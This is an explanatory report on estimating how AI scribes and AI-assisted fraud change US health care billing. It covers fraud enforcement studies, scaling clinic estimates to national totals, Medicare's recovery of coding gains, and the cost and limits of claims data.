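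Delay can't explain the fall in ambulance rides, because a patient can't take Tuesday's ride to dialysis three weeks later. It might explain a fall in back injections under Medicare's current prior-authorization experiment. The remaining possibility is that patients who needed an ambulance lost it. But dialysis patients missed almost no sessions, and the researchers could rule out a drop of even 0.6%. The evidence on deaths is less precise, because the confidence interval includes a rise of about 15%. Among people who still rode, the shares who were hospitalized or died in the same month rose, which suggests that the rule mostly removed healthier riders.

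Most of the rides were therefore probably unnecessary by Medicare's standard, though the study can't show how many met the legal definition of fraud. Leder-Luis, a co-author, says about 100 of the 3,000 companies were prosecuted. Counting prosecutions would have identified the problem in only about 3% of firms, even though payments fell by two thirds once checks began.

He has since become deputy head of the White House task force on fraud. He argues that civil suits work better against large organisations, which have assets to lose. In *Reducing Waste through Anti-Fraud Enforcement*, Howard and Leder-Luis (2026) studied lawsuits brought at different times against hospitals accused of admitting emergency patients unnecessarily. Admission rates fell by 3.6 percentage points without an increase in deaths, saving Medicare an estimated $1.3 billion over five years.

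Governments usually crack down where billing is growing fastest, which violates the parallel trends assumption. *Overlapping Policy Interventions* (Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2025) deals with this problem in home health care, meaning nursing and therapy in the patient's home. Federal strike forces prosecuted suspected fraud in some areas, and in others Medicare barred new agencies from billing it. Spending in the strike-force areas had been climbing steeply and began falling when the strike forces arrived. The researchers projected what each county would have spent without these measures. To avoid exaggerating the effect, they assumed that growth would have slowed over time. They estimated that strike forces cut spending by about 9% and the bans by about 22%. Both figures depend on the projection, although matching each county to others with similar growth gave similar results.

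Researchers can also train a model on prosecuted cases to estimate fraud where nobody was prosecuted. In *Medicare Home Health Fraud*, Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2026) trained one to recognise agencies that strike forces had prosecuted in nine districts, then applied it to the other 85. They estimate that fraudulent agencies billed 3.4% of Medicare's home health spending in 2008, about $520 million. The nine districts had 40% of the spending and 65% of the estimated fraud, so fraud made up about 5.5% of spending there and 2% elsewhere. Applying the 5.5% rate to the whole country would have overstated the total by more than 60%.

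The model can detect only the kind of fraud that strike forces would have prosecuted. One sign of this fraud is unusually uniform care, but forgers could easily use a language model to vary the paperwork from patient to patient. A model trained on cases from 2009 to 2013 might then detect less fraud in 2026 simply because forgers had better tools.

None of these enforcement shocks isolates AI, but a narrower one could come closer. For example, Medicare could stop accepting recorded consent for equipment orders in five states and require a live call instead. Suppliers with fake recordings would lose most of their orders, while those with genuine customers would lose few. The drop in billing in those states would provide an estimate of how much billing relied on fake recordings, including those made without AI.

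### Impossible bills and services that are hard to fake

Some claims can't be true because they imply more hours than a doctor could work. Fang and Gong (2017), cited by Eliason and colleagues, added up the time that doctors' billed services should take and looked for doctors with unrealistically long hours. For example, a doctor who bills 40 established patients in a day at level 4, all by time, has claimed at least 20 hours of work. The test can be run without an investigator, but it finds only careless billers. A doctor who works six hours and bills for ten passes it, and software could keep every day's total plausible.

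AI can also make honest doctors look fraudulent. If researchers assume that a visit billed by difficulty rather than time takes 30 minutes, they will estimate that 30 visits took 15 hours. A doctor whose AI scribe has cut each visit to 20 minutes would have finished them in 10 hours. Researchers would need to update the assumed times for doctors who use scribes to avoid mistaking faster work for fraud.

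Another check is to look for matching records from other providers. An emergency ambulance ride should end at a hospital, which sends its own claim. Eliason and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Sanghavi and others that found no matching hospital visit for nearly 2% of emergency rides. A hip replacement is even harder to fake because the surgeon, the anaesthetist and the hospital all bill for it. The check is less useful for a brace sent by post, which creates almost no records with other providers.

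One approach is to compare billing for services that are easy to fake with billing for services that are hard to fake. If billing for posted braces grows by 30% after voice cloning becomes cheap and billing for hip replacements grows by 10%, the 20-point gap might be due to fraud. But AI may not have caused that fraud. In the Gold Rush case, stolen identities alone produced billions of dollars in catheter claims. A better comparison would use two products that are equally easy to fake, only one of which requires recorded consent. Stolen identities help with faking claims for both, but voice cloning should help mainly with the one that requires a recording.

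### What would identify AI's own part

Investigators could record in their case files whether the defendants used AI, for which step of the scheme, from what date, and which claims passed through that step. Prosecutors need much of this information to prove a case, but press releases seldom include it. With the dates, a researcher could compare a scheme's billing before and after the defendants began using AI, then compare that change with the change in similar schemes that never used it.

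Investigators' files cover only detected fraud, and AI schemes may be easier or harder to detect than others. Suppose 20 of 400 files, or 5%, involve AI, and investigators catch 10% of ordinary schemes. If they catch 5% of AI schemes, the 20 files represent 400 schemes and the other 380 represent 3,800, so AI's true share is 9.5%. If they catch 20% of AI schemes, the share is 2.6%. Random audits that contact patients could narrow that range, provided the auditors record how each fraud was committed.

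A national estimate requires the total amount of fraud, the share that involved AI, and how much of that share would have happened anyway. Leder-Luis puts the total at "probably at least $100 Billion" a year for federal health programmes, without showing a calculation. If that total is right, the invented shares above would put the fraud added by AI anywhere from nothing to $9.5 billion a year. Nobody has measured the real shares, so any precise national estimate of AI-caused fraud is currently a guess.

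## How does an effect at some clinics become a national figure?

The insurers' figures of $942 million and $2.3 billion are totals that nobody has tied to AI. The clinic studies have the opposite problem. UCSF's estimate concerns a known tool, but it covers 1,565 physicians at one health system. The tempting way to get a national total from it is to multiply. If a scribe brings in $3,044 a year per physician, and an assumed 500,000 American physicians end up using one, the national effect is

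$3,044 × 500,000 = $1.52 billion a year.

### Multiplying by 500,000

The result depends heavily on which study's estimate the calculation starts with. The table shows the same calculation for the other controlled estimates, using Medicare's 2025 conversion factor to turn RVUs into dollars for the studies that counted RVUs.

| Estimate | Extra billing per physician per year | For 500,000 physicians |
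|---|---|---|
| Holmgren and colleagues, low end of the 95% interval | $1,447 | $0.7 billion |
| Rotenstein and colleagues | $2,004 | $1.0 billion |
| Holmgren and colleagues, central estimate | $3,044 | $1.5 billion |
| Holmgren and colleagues, high end of the interval | $4,626 | $2.3 billion |
| Aslim and colleagues | $13,586 | $6.8 billion |

Aslim and colleagues estimate a national "cost-adjusted value" of $1.6 million to $1 billion, but the paper doesn't explain how they calculated it. The top of the range is 625 times the bottom, which comes to $3.20 per physician for 500,000 physicians. Multiplying their own per-physician estimate by 500,000 gives about $6.8 billion, nearly seven times the top of the range. Subscription costs don't explain the gap, because 500,000 subscriptions at $300–500 a month would cost $1.8–3.0 billion a year, leaving $3.8–5.0 billion. The range also describes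 the value of extra output after costs, so it doesn't measure an increase in what payers spend.

Even with the right study, the average gain among early adopters may not apply to everyone else. About 45% of the UCSF physicians took up the scribe. If the rest gained half as much, the average gain across all physicians would fall to about $2,200 and the total to $1.1 billion. Later adopters could also gain more, for example if they have been leaving more diagnoses out of their notes.

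In the network that Aslim and colleagues studied, primary care physicians drafted an average of 56 notes a month with the scribe, and other physicians drafted 18. If billing rises with use, a national figure needs a separate estimate of the billing effect for each specialty, weighted by the number of doctors in that specialty nationwide.

The extra visits are a bigger problem because some may not be new. UCSF's adopters saw 0.80 more patients a week, which for 500,000 physicians would be about 21 million more visits a year. Some of those patients would otherwise have waited longer or gone without care, but others would have seen a different doctor. A visit that moves from one clinic to another adds nothing to national spending. If it moves from a comparison doctor to an adopter, the study counts it twice, as a loss for one and a gain for the other. Roughly half of the extra billing at UCSF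 came from extra visits, so if all of those visits had moved from elsewhere, the $1.52 billion estimate would fall to about $0.8 billion.

Medicare's rates are also the wrong price for most patients, since private insurers negotiate their own and may downcode claims. However, the $3,044 excludes hospital care and probably practice expenses. Holmgren said in Healthcare Brew's *The benefits and hidden costs of AI scribes* that the UCSF figure is modest because office billing is "not the moneymaker" for large health systems.

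Better data on later adopters, where patients came from and what insurers actually paid could fix all of these errors. The total could still be wrong, because comparing adopters with non-adopters can't detect an effect that reaches both.

### A $6 effect that adds $1

Suppose half the clinics in a market adopt an AI scribe that raises their payment by $6 a visit. Insurers respond to the higher bills by cutting every clinic's rate by $2 a visit.

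| Change in payment per visit | Adopters | Non-adopters | Market average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scribe | +$6 | $0 | +$3 |
| Insurers' rate cut | −$2 | −$2 | −$2 |
| Total | +$4 | −$2 | +$1 |

A difference-in-differences study gives an estimate of $4 − (−$2) = $6, with or without the cut. Multiplying $6 by the half of clinics that adopted gives an average rise of $3, three times the true average of $1.

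Truth on the Market's *The Invisible Hand Screws Up Your Regression* (2025) describes a framework that separates three quantities people tend to confuse. The first is the gap between adopters and non-adopters, which is $6. The second is the change for adopters, including the rate cut, which is $4. The third is the effect of adoption across the whole market, which depends on how the rate cut grows with adoption. If insurers cut rates by $2 when half the clinics adopt and by $4 when all of them do, full adoption raises the average payment by $2.

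A clinic deciding whether to buy a scribe should still use the $6, because it will face the lower rates either way.

Economists call the part that the comparison leaves out the "missing intercept". *From Cross-section to Aggregates*, a set of lecture slides by the economist Benjamin Moll, explains it with one equation. Adapted to clinics, it is

*y*ᵢₜ = α + β*x*ᵢₜ + γ*X*ₜ + εᵢₜ.

As in the standard regression, *y*ᵢₜ is a clinic's payment per visit and *x*ᵢₜ indicates whether it has a scribe. The new term, *X*ₜ, is the share of all clinics that have one. β is a clinic's own gain from having a scribe, and γ is the effect on every clinic of going from no adoption to full adoption. In the example, β is $6 and γ is −$4, so full adoption raises the average payment by β + γ = $2. *X*ₜ is the same for every clinic in a given period, so a regression with a constant for each period includes γ*X*ₜ in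 that constant and can't separate it from inflation or any other change that affected every clinic. The newer estimators also miss γ, because they subtract the comparison group's change.

Moll's example is a well-known study of import competition from China. It compared American regions, scaled up the result, and attributed a quarter of the decline in US manufacturing jobs to that competition. Moll points out that this scaling is valid only under strong assumptions, because regions trade with each other and workers move between them.

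### How the common effect arises

Insurers are already responding to higher bills. According to PHTI, their measures include lowering visit levels across the board and paying less for certain billing modifiers, the add-ons that mark a service as separate or unusual. Several insurers paused or withdrew such policies after doctors objected. PHTI warns that the cuts may fall hardest on clinics that never had the software, the ones that lose $2 in the example.

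The error depends on how insurers respond. If they cut only the adopters' rates by $2, the study's estimate would be $4, which is the adopters' actual gain. Some participants in PHTI's workshop similarly proposed paying less for level 4 and 5 visits at practices whose coding suddenly rises.

An insurer that expects higher bills raises premiums for all its members, including those whose doctors don't use AI to write their notes. A study of payments to clinics can't show who pays those premiums.

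Rival clinics may also copy the adopters without buying anything, for example by sending their doctors on a coding course. If half of clinics adopt, and payments rise by $6 at adopters and $1 at the others, the measured difference is $5. Scaling that up gives an average rise of $2.50 across all clinics, but the true average is $3.50.

### Ways to recover it

One remedy is to compare whole markets that have different shares of adopters, using the average payment across all clinics in each market as the outcome. Visits that move between clinics in the same market then cancel out, and it doesn't matter how a local rate cut is split between adopters and other clinics. How well this works for rate cuts depends on whether insurers make those decisions locally.

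| Average change in payment per visit | No clinics adopt | Half adopt | All adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers set rates market by market | $0 | +$1 | +$2 |
| Insurers cut rates by $2 everywhere | −$2 | +$1 | +$4 |

In the first row, moving from no adoption to full adoption raises payments by $2, which is the right answer. In the second row, the difference is $6, the same as in the clinic study, because the cut also reached the markets without scribes. Cigna's downcoding policy may be an example of the second row. Comparing markets is also less precise, since a study with millions of visits may have only a hundred markets. Markets where many clinics buy scribes also probably differ from the others in other ways.

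Researchers can also measure spillovers directly by studying only non-adopters. They can test whether patients moved by comparing non-adopting clinics near an adopter with similar ones far from any adopter. They can test whether rates fell by comparing payments to non-adopters from insurers with different shares of adopting clinics. Suppose 70% of the clinics that insurer A pays have scribes, against 10% for insurer B, and that payments to non-adopters fall by $2.80 at A and by $0.40 at B. The $2.40 gap for a 60-point difference in adoption implies a $4 fall at full adoption, which is the γ in the example. This method assumes that A had no other reason to cut rates, and it misses any response that A and B share.

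The last option is to add the common effect from a model. *The Missing Intercept* (Wolf, 2023) does this for household spending. It gives conditions under which extra private spending spreads through the economy in the same way as extra government spending, so that historical evidence on government spending can be used to estimate the common effect of private spending. For the 2008 tax rebates, the estimated common effect was close to zero. *Estimating the Missing Intercept* (Matthes, Nagasaka and Schwartzman, 2025) proposes a statistical method that estimates the common and individual effects together.

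For scribes, the model would have to include how insurers set rates. If past contracts showed that insurers recover two thirds of any unexpected rise in bills, the $3 average gain in the half-adopted market would imply a $2 rate cut and a net rise of $1. That estimate would be only as reliable as the two-thirds assumption, and Moll guesses that no general solution exists.

### When the whole market changed at once

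The common effect can also make the national figure larger than the small-scale one. The best-known case in health care is the start of Medicare in 1966. *The Aggregate Effects of Health Insurance* (Finkelstein, 2007) used it to test what individual-level studies had implied about insurance and spending.

Medicare covered nearly all elderly Americans at once, so no region was left without it, but it added more coverage in some regions than in others. In 1963, 49% of elderly people in New England lacked substantial private hospital insurance, compared with 88% in Alabama, Kentucky, Mississippi and Tennessee. Finkelstein compared how much the trend in hospital spending shifted after 1965 in markets where Medicare had added a lot of coverage and in markets where it had added less. She estimates that Medicare raised hospital spending by 37% in its first five years.

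The individual-level evidence came from the RAND Health Insurance Experiment, which assigned people to different insurance plans from 1974 to 1982. Its results imply that giving an uninsured person a plan like Medicare raises that person's hospital spending by 37%, which is the same number by coincidence. About 75% of elderly people gained coverage, and the elderly accounted for 20% of hospital spending, so the experiment predicts a rise in total hospital spending of

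37% × 0.75 × 0.20 = 5.6%.

Finkelstein's estimate is more than six times as large. One likely reason is that insuring millions of people leads to new hospitals, but insuring a few thousand people scattered over several cities doesn't. She attributes about half of the 37% to new hospitals. In one version of her analysis, the estimate was 23% when she followed individual hospitals and 46% when she followed whole markets, whose totals include hospitals that opened during the study. The estimates are imprecise enough that chance could explain the difference. She also found weaker evidence that Medicare sped up the spread of heart surgery units and intensive care for heart patients, which hospitals could then use for patients of any age.

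The comparison has weaknesses. The RAND experiment excluded people aged 62 and over, who might respond more strongly to insurance, though probably not six times as strongly. Spending was also following different trends in different regions before 1965, and Finkelstein's result assumes those differences would have continued without Medicare. The result held when she left out the South, where the civil rights movement and a hospital-building programme were changing care in the same years. Her regression has a constant for each year, so it omits anything Medicare did equally in every region. It therefore recovers the part of the missing intercept that arises within a market, but not the national part.

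Scribes could have a similar effect. A trial that gives them to 100 doctors won't lead a health system to open a new clinic, but cheaper documentation everywhere might. A study that follows only doctors who were there from the start would leave out any new clinic.

### How Medicare took back coding gains from hospitals

Medicare once measured a national rise in coding and recovered the extra payments. In fiscal year 2008, it replaced 538 DRGs with 745 new ones that paid more for stays with serious complications. Officials expected hospitals to record complications more thoroughly in response. By law, changes to the DRGs and their weights can't raise or lower total payments to hospitals.

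The change applied to nearly every hospital at once, so CMS couldn't compare adopters with non-adopters. Instead, it sorted the same claims under both the old and new DRGs. MedPAC (2010) repeated the calculation. As a simplified example, suppose earlier claims have an average weight of 1.50 under both sets of DRGs, while the 2009 claims average 1.60 under the old set and 1.69 under the new one. The rise from 1.50 to 1.60 could reflect sicker patients, and the further 5.6% rise to 1.69 is the response to the new DRGs.

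MedPAC slightly overstates the case in saying that this difference can't be real because the cases are identical. A true increase in major complications would also raise the new average by more than the old. But the pattern makes it unlikely that patients were sicker. In DRG families with three severity levels, the share of stays with a major complication rose by more than 6 percentage points in 2008 alone. Of the 259 families that the new system split by severity, all but one showed essentially the same shift.

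| Share of hospital payments | 2008 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative rise due to coding | 2.5% | 5.4% |
| Cumulative cut that Congress allowed in advance | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| Overpayment | 1.9% | 3.9% |

The overpayments for the two years came to $6.9 billion. CMS had planned cuts in advance, of 1.2% in 2008 and 1.8% in each of the next two years, but Congress reduced them, according to CMS (2009). To recover the money, CMS kept hospitals' rates 2.9% lower in 2011 and 2012, according to its *Medicare's FY 2012 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System Final Rule* (2011), which also describes a permanent cut of 3.9%, starting with 2.0% in 2012. Congress later ordered CMS to recover another $11 billion between 2014 and 2017, according to the agency's *Estimate of Medicare Documentation and Coding Adjustments* (2016).

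These cuts correspond to the $2 in the clinic example. They applied to hospitals whether or not they had changed their coding, so a hospital with unchanged records lost money. A study comparing the two groups would have found that better coding increased revenue, but would have missed the money recovered through the cuts.

CMS can't easily repeat the exercise for AI, because the method needs an old and a new set of DRGs, and hospitals are adopting coding software without a change in DRGs. Budget neutrality applies to changes that CMS makes to DRGs, so it doesn't cancel a rise in coding that comes from software.

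### Do the rules for physicians' fees offset higher coding?

If physicians bill more of their visits at level 4, Medicare pays more, and its fees don't fall to compensate. The physician fee schedule has a budget-neutrality rule, but it covers only changes in the relative value units (RVUs) that CMS assigns to services. If such changes would move total spending by more than $20 million a year, CMS has to adjust the conversion factor to compensate. An older formula did tie fees to growth in spending on physicians' services, but Congress repeatedly blocked the cuts it called for and repealed the formula in 2015.

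The rule also limits one remedy discussed at PHTI's workshop, which is to lower the RVUs of services that AI has made quicker. CMS would have to return the savings through a higher conversion factor. That would move money from physicians who bill many level 4 visits to those who bill few, without reducing Medicare spending.

### The yearly estimate for Medicare Advantage

The other official precedent is private Medicare Advantage plans, where the measurement is made every year. MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) projects that members' risk scores in 2026 will be about 10% higher than they would be in traditional Medicare. The law requires CMS to cut the plans' scores by at least 5.9%, and CMS has never cut them by more. That leaves scores about 4% too high, which costs $22 billion.

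The cut is again uniform. In 2024, 16% of members were in plans whose coding was below the level the cut assumes, while eight insurers' coding averaged more than 20% above traditional Medicare's. People in traditional Medicare also pay part of the cost. MedPAC estimates that overpayments to Medicare Advantage from all causes, $76 billion in total, will raise the premiums beneficiaries pay for doctors' services by $11 billion in 2026, or about $175 each. Coding's proportional share would be about $50 each.

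Insurers dispute MedPAC's method. Buck's memo *MedPAC* (2026), written for the Better Medicare Alliance, which lobbies for Medicare Advantage, cites an analysis by CMS leaders that puts the difference in coding at 1.5–2%. If that figure is comparable with MedPAC's 4%, the cost is $8–11 billion instead of $22 billion. USC Schaeffer Center's *MedPAC Findings Versus the Insurance Industry* defends MedPAC's estimate. The official estimates differ by a factor of two or more, even with claims for tens of millions of people and years of practice. A national figure for AI scribes that rests on one health system should therefore have a much wider range.

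MedPAC's yearly estimate can't measure AI's effect either. It fell from 14% in 2024 to a projected 10% in 2026, while scribes were spreading, because Medicare phased in a new formula that gives plans less credit for extra diagnoses. The estimate also compares risk scores in private plans with those in traditional Medicare, so if scribes raise both by 2%, the gap hardly changes.

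## What data are needed, and who can get them?

MedPAC can estimate the extra coding in Medicare Advantage every year because it knows which patients are in private plans. A researcher with millions of claims usually doesn't know which clinicians had an AI scribe. To estimate what scribes do to costs, and whether the extra codes are right, a study needs at least the following for the same clinicians:

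- claims with the code billed, the code the insurer accepted, and the amounts the insurer and the patient paid
- the date each clinician started using the tool, and the share of visits they used it for afterwards
- the product and its version, because some products suggest codes and vendors keep updating them
- clinical records, preferably with recordings of some visits, so that reviewers can check the codes
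- several years of data from before adoption, which for office visits should ideally go back to 2021, when the coding rules changed

| Holder | Payments | AI use | Clinical records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare | Yes, for traditional Medicare | No | No |
| State all-payer databases | Yes, without most self-insured employers | No | No |
| Pooled commercial claims | Yes | No, and often no provider names | No |
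| Electronic-record networks | Rarely | Rarely | Diagnoses, tests and prescriptions |
| Insurers | Yes, for their own members | No | Notes they have asked for |
| Health systems | Yes, for their own patients | Yes | Yes |
| Scribe vendors | Only what customers share | Yes | Drafts and transcripts, often for a short time |

Health systems come closest to having all the data needed, but each has only its own. Researchers studying many systems have to combine claims from one source with AI adoption records from another.

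### Who is really using the tool?

Press releases are the easiest source of adoption dates, but many systems never issue one, and those systems end up in the comparison group.

Surveys reach more hospitals. The main national one is the American Hospital Association's yearly survey of hospital technology, and the association is asking about AI again this year (American Hospital Association, 2026). Hospitals had to answer the *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (American Hospital Association, 2025) as of the day they completed it, so a "yes" means that the hospital started using AI at some point before that day. Hospitals completed the 2024 round between April and September (Becker's Hospital Review, *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*). If a hospital answered "no" in June 2024 and "yes" in June 2025, it could have started on any day in between.

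Definitions of adoption can also be loose. Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI use case all health systems are adopting* covers a Duke Health survey in which all 43 health systems reported "adoption activities" with AI scribes, a phrase that could include a pilot with ten doctors. Researchers at Emory University's Rollins School of Public Health found that 62% of 2,784 hospitals using Epic's records had adopted a scribe by 2025, but they relied on listings in Epic's online marketplace that included health systems still installing one.

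A health system's own records are better, but licences and eligibility dates still overstate use. *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment* shows the size of this overstatement in the Cleveland Clinic's rollout.

| Cleveland Clinic clinicians | Number | Share of those eligible |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible for the scribe | 6,130 | 100% |
| Attended the training | 5,748 | 94% |
| Used the scribe at least once | 4,826 | 79% |

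After a year, clinicians who had used the scribe at least 50 times were using it in 70% of eligible visits. If all 4,826 users had used it at that rate, it would have covered only about 55% of visits by all eligible clinicians, assuming each had the same number of visits. The true share is lower because the 70% excludes clinicians who used it fewer than 50 times. The Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Delivery Systems* (2025) describes the same pattern elsewhere, with heavy users, occasional users, and clinicians who tried a scribe and stopped.

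Rollout dates can be wrong for individuals too. The clinic first enrolled clinicians who had tested other scribes in its pilot, so at launch they switched scribes rather than starting to use one. Some systems also have only one rollout date, so researchers can't compare earlier and later adopters. *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* describes an academic system that gave thousands of clinicians access on a single day.

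### What the errors cost

Suppose a scribe adds $6 per visit for clinicians who use it. A researcher sorts clinics by press release, but only 60% of the clinicians at "adopting" clinics use a scribe, and 30% of those at "non-adopting" clinics do too. If nobody used one before the study began, the researcher will find

(0.60 − 0.30) × $6 = $1.80.

The estimate is 70% too low. Detecting it also takes about 11 times as many clinicians, because the number needed rises with the square of the shrinkage, (6 ÷ 1.8)². A study that needed 200 clinicians with perfect adoption data would need about 2,200 without them.

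Researchers who know the two shares can recover the $6 by dividing the comparison's result by the difference between the shares, as they can for hospitals they identify from billing behaviour. But the corrected estimate is sensitive to errors in the shares. If only 50% of the "adopters" really use the tool, the comparison gives $1.20, and dividing that by the assumed difference of 0.30 gives $4 instead of $6.

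The error also changes as a tool spreads. In the table, the scribe adds $6 per visit for its users in every year.

| | "Adopters" who use a scribe | "Non-adopters" who use a scribe | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 50% | 10% | $2.40 |
| 2025 | 60% | 30% | $1.80 |
| 2026 | 80% | 70% | $0.60 |

An insurer looking at the last column could conclude that its downcoding policy was working, or that doctors had tired of the tool.

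Misclassification can also make an estimate too large if the health systems that publicise their AI have the best results. Suppose 10 of 20 systems use a scribe. Three announce it and gain $10 per visit, while the other seven users don't announce it and gain $2. Comparing the three with the other 17 systems gives an estimated gain of about $9.20 per visit, but the average gain among users is $4.40.

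The best evidence on how much the choice of date matters comes from a software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer announced a goal of doubling the number of code changes per engineer with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* used the company's logs from two AI coding tools to date each developer's first use. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use. After accounting for each developer's own use, the change at the announcement date was small, between −5% and +10% depending on the statistical model. A health system's launch date is similar to that announcement date, because clinicians can start using AI then but many start later.

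The logs are incomplete, because the log for one of the two tools began only in July 2025 and neither log covers AI that developers used elsewhere. Logs also don't remove self-selection, since early adopters were already far more productive than their colleagues. The researchers are less sure of the size of the gain than of its direction. Their preferred estimate is 46% by April 2026, including the part of the gain that grew with use. The two newer estimators, which measure a single average increase at adoption, give about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level.

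### Medicare's files

Medicare claims are the best national source of data on payments. Researchers apply through the Research Data Assistance Center (ResDAC), and a privacy board at CMS reviews the request. Companies can also apply, with an extra review of whether the project could exploit patients or lead to fraud. Everyone who handles the data must be physically in the United States. According to CMS's *Data Available to Researchers*, files that identify patients take three to five months to arrive, and files without direct identifiers take two to three weeks. ResDAC has warned of a backlog that adds to these times.

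Most researchers work inside a secure online centre run by CMS. The table adds up the prices in CMS's *Chronic Conditions Warehouse (CCW) Virtual Research Data Center (VRDC) Fees* (2026) for a project with one user.

| | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher, SAS software only | $35,000 | $23,000 |
| Researcher, with R and Python | $40,000 | $28,000 |
| Company, SAS software only | $45,000 | $33,000 |
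| Company, with R and Python | $57,000 | $40,000 |

A second researcher costs another $20,000 or $22,000 in the first year, and monthly updates of the data cost $15,000.

The alternative is a physical copy kept at a university, but CMS limits copies of physicians' claims to 20% of the Medicare population. A doctor with 300 Medicare patients would have about 60 in the sample. That works for averages over thousands of doctors but poorly for studying the 66 doctors in a small trial.

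In February 2024 CMS proposed to end physical copies. AcademyHealth, the professional society for health services researchers, led a campaign against the plan, and in 2026 CMS postponed it indefinitely. Instead, stricter security standards took effect on 11 August (ResDAC, *Updated Security Requirements*, 2026). Teams must now also destroy the physical media within 90 days of shipment.

Researchers must publish their findings, but a blog post is enough. They may take only aggregate results out of the secure centre, and may not publish counts of 1 to 10 patients. CMS must approve any link to other data. If a researcher wants to link patients' charts to their claims, CMS does the matching itself, using identifiers such as Social Security numbers. Linking a list of clinicians and their adoption dates also needs approval but requires no patient identifiers, so it should be easier.

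Researchers can study recent adoption with the monthly updates, which are available only in the secure centre (ResDAC, *New Monthly Data Access*). But claims arrive late and change. The Chronic Conditions Warehouse's *Original Medicare Claims and Part D Events Maturity* (2026) followed every claim for care in July 2023. For most types of care, at least 95% of claims had reached their final form four months after the month of service, and home health claims took a month longer. In December 2026, a careful researcher could therefore use claims for care up to July 2026.

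Recent claims data could make scribes seem to increase visits when they only speed up billing. One month after the month of service, CMS had received 89% of physicians' claims. If scribes help doctors finish their notes sooner, CMS might by then have received 92% of the claims from doctors who use them, against 89% from other doctors. The users would appear to have 3.4% more visits even if they had seen no extra patients. That is twice the 1.7% rise that Rotenstein and colleagues found at five academic centres.

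Medicare's files contain no clinical notes and nothing about AI use. They are also less complete for Medicare Advantage, because private plans report their members' visits and diagnoses but not what they paid. ResDAC's *News updates from CMS* announces the first phase of the 2024 data, with an enhancement planned for early 2027, so researchers can't yet study 2025.

### State databases, pooled claims and record networks

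More than a dozen states run all-payer claims databases, which collect claims from private insurers, Medicaid and usually Medicare. These databases would be ideal for comparing insurers at the same clinic if they were complete, but only some self-insured employers send their claims. These employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves, and they cover more than 60% of Americans with insurance through work. In *Gobeille v. Liberty Mutual* (2016), the Supreme Court ruled that Vermont could not force a self-insured employer's health plan to hand over its claims, because federal law governs how such plans report.

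The gap can bias a study as well as shrink its sample. If a large local employer moves to self-insurance in the year a clinic buys an AI scribe, the employer's workers disappear from the database, and the clinic's visits seem to fall.

Each state sets its own terms, which usually include an application to a review committee, a fee and limits on publishing prices for named insurers. For example, SPARCS, New York's hospital database, lists review times of two to ten months for limited data and two to eighteen months for identifiable data. A researcher who applied for identifiable data today could wait until mid-2028.

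Maryland's health information exchange, CRISP, sells data closer to what a scribe study needs. It collects records from providers across the state and will match them to a researcher's own data, such as a list of scribe users. CRISP's *Fee Schedule* (2026) lists $20,000 for the basic service, $5,000 to add data from the state's hospital rate commission and at least $20,000 to match outside data. With 15% for overhead, the total is at least $51,750, though organisations based in Maryland get a 50% discount before overhead. Maryland sets its own hospital rates, so studying hospital coding there would teach researchers little about DRG payments elsewhere.

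Researchers can also license pooled commercial claims from the Health Care Cost Institute or from data companies. These include many self-insured employers, which state databases lack. But licences commonly forbid naming insurers, and in many files a code replaces each hospital's or doctor's identity. Without names, researchers can't match claims to the date an organization adopted AI, even when they have a reliable date.

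Epic Cosmos, a network of electronic health records, provides diagnoses, tests and prescriptions from many health systems within weeks, but it is a poor source for what insurers paid. Neprash and Barnett used it to measure the early effect of Medicare's prior-authorization experiment. Access is mostly limited to researchers at organisations that contribute records, and contributors don't want rivals to be able to identify them in published results.

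### What insurers and vendors hold

Insurers know which claims they lowered or refused and hold the notes they asked for, but they choose what to publish. Outsiders can apply to use Medicare's claims, but they have no right to use the claims behind the Blue Cross and Blue Shield Association's $942 million figure.

Some data on how insurers handle prior authorization are now public. A 2024 CMS rule requires Medicare Advantage plans, Medicaid programmes and plans on the federal insurance marketplace to post yearly statistics, and the first set, for 2025, was due by 31 March 2026. The statistics include the shares of requests approved, refused, and approved after appeal, and the average and median time to a decision.

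The figures exclude drugs and combine all other services, so they can hide an algorithm's effect on one of them. Suppose a plan receives 10,000 requests a year, 500 of them for nursing homes and rehabilitation. If it refuses 20% of those 500 and 4% of the rest, its published refusal rate is 4.8%. If new software then doubles the refusal rate for nursing homes and rehabilitation, the published rate rises only to 5.8%. Plans don't have to report whether software took part in the decisions. The figures required by the rule also start in 2025, when many insurers were already using AI. The statistics are better for finding plans that deserve a closer look than for estimating an effect.

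Scribe vendors hold the best record of who used which version on which day. They handle patients' data on behalf of health systems and can share only what contracts and privacy law allow, so a researcher usually has to go through the health system. Vendors use the data in their own reports. Fierce Healthcare's *Sharp HealthCare, MaineHealth, other large systems share ROI impact from Abridge* describes a report based on visit-level data, with measures such as work RVUs per visit and the share of billed money that the health system collects. Independent researchers lack these measures. Abridge presented results from four health systems, all of which reported notable gains.

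### The Minnesota study

The most ambitious attempt to get around these limits is a national study led by Hannah Neprash and Paige Nong at the University of Minnesota. It runs from January to December 2026 on a grant of $49,996, according to the NIHCM Foundation's *The Effect of Ambient AI Scribes on Productivity, Coding Intensity, and Spending*. The foundation is a nonprofit with close ties to Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers. A year's access to Medicare's secure data centre for one person, with SAS and monthly updates, would cost $50,000, about as much as the whole grant. The university may already hold files that the team could reuse with CMS's approval.

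According to McDill's (2026) description for the university, the researchers will compare clinicians at health systems before and after adoption, using Medicare claims from across the country. They will measure the number of patients and visits, the diagnoses recorded per visit, the share of high-intensity visits, total spending, and spending per visit. They also plan to separate the rise in spending due to extra visits from the rise due to more intensive coding. According to the foundation's summary, the study will also include data on privately insured patients.

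If the study dates adoption by health system, it will estimate the effect of having access to a scribe, which isn't directly comparable with the estimates for users. At UCSF, for example, the $254 a month per adopter comes to about $113 averaged over all the physicians in the study.

Medicare claims alone would also miss some of the extra visits. If a doctor fills two new appointments a month with privately insured patients, Medicare's files will show no change in productivity.

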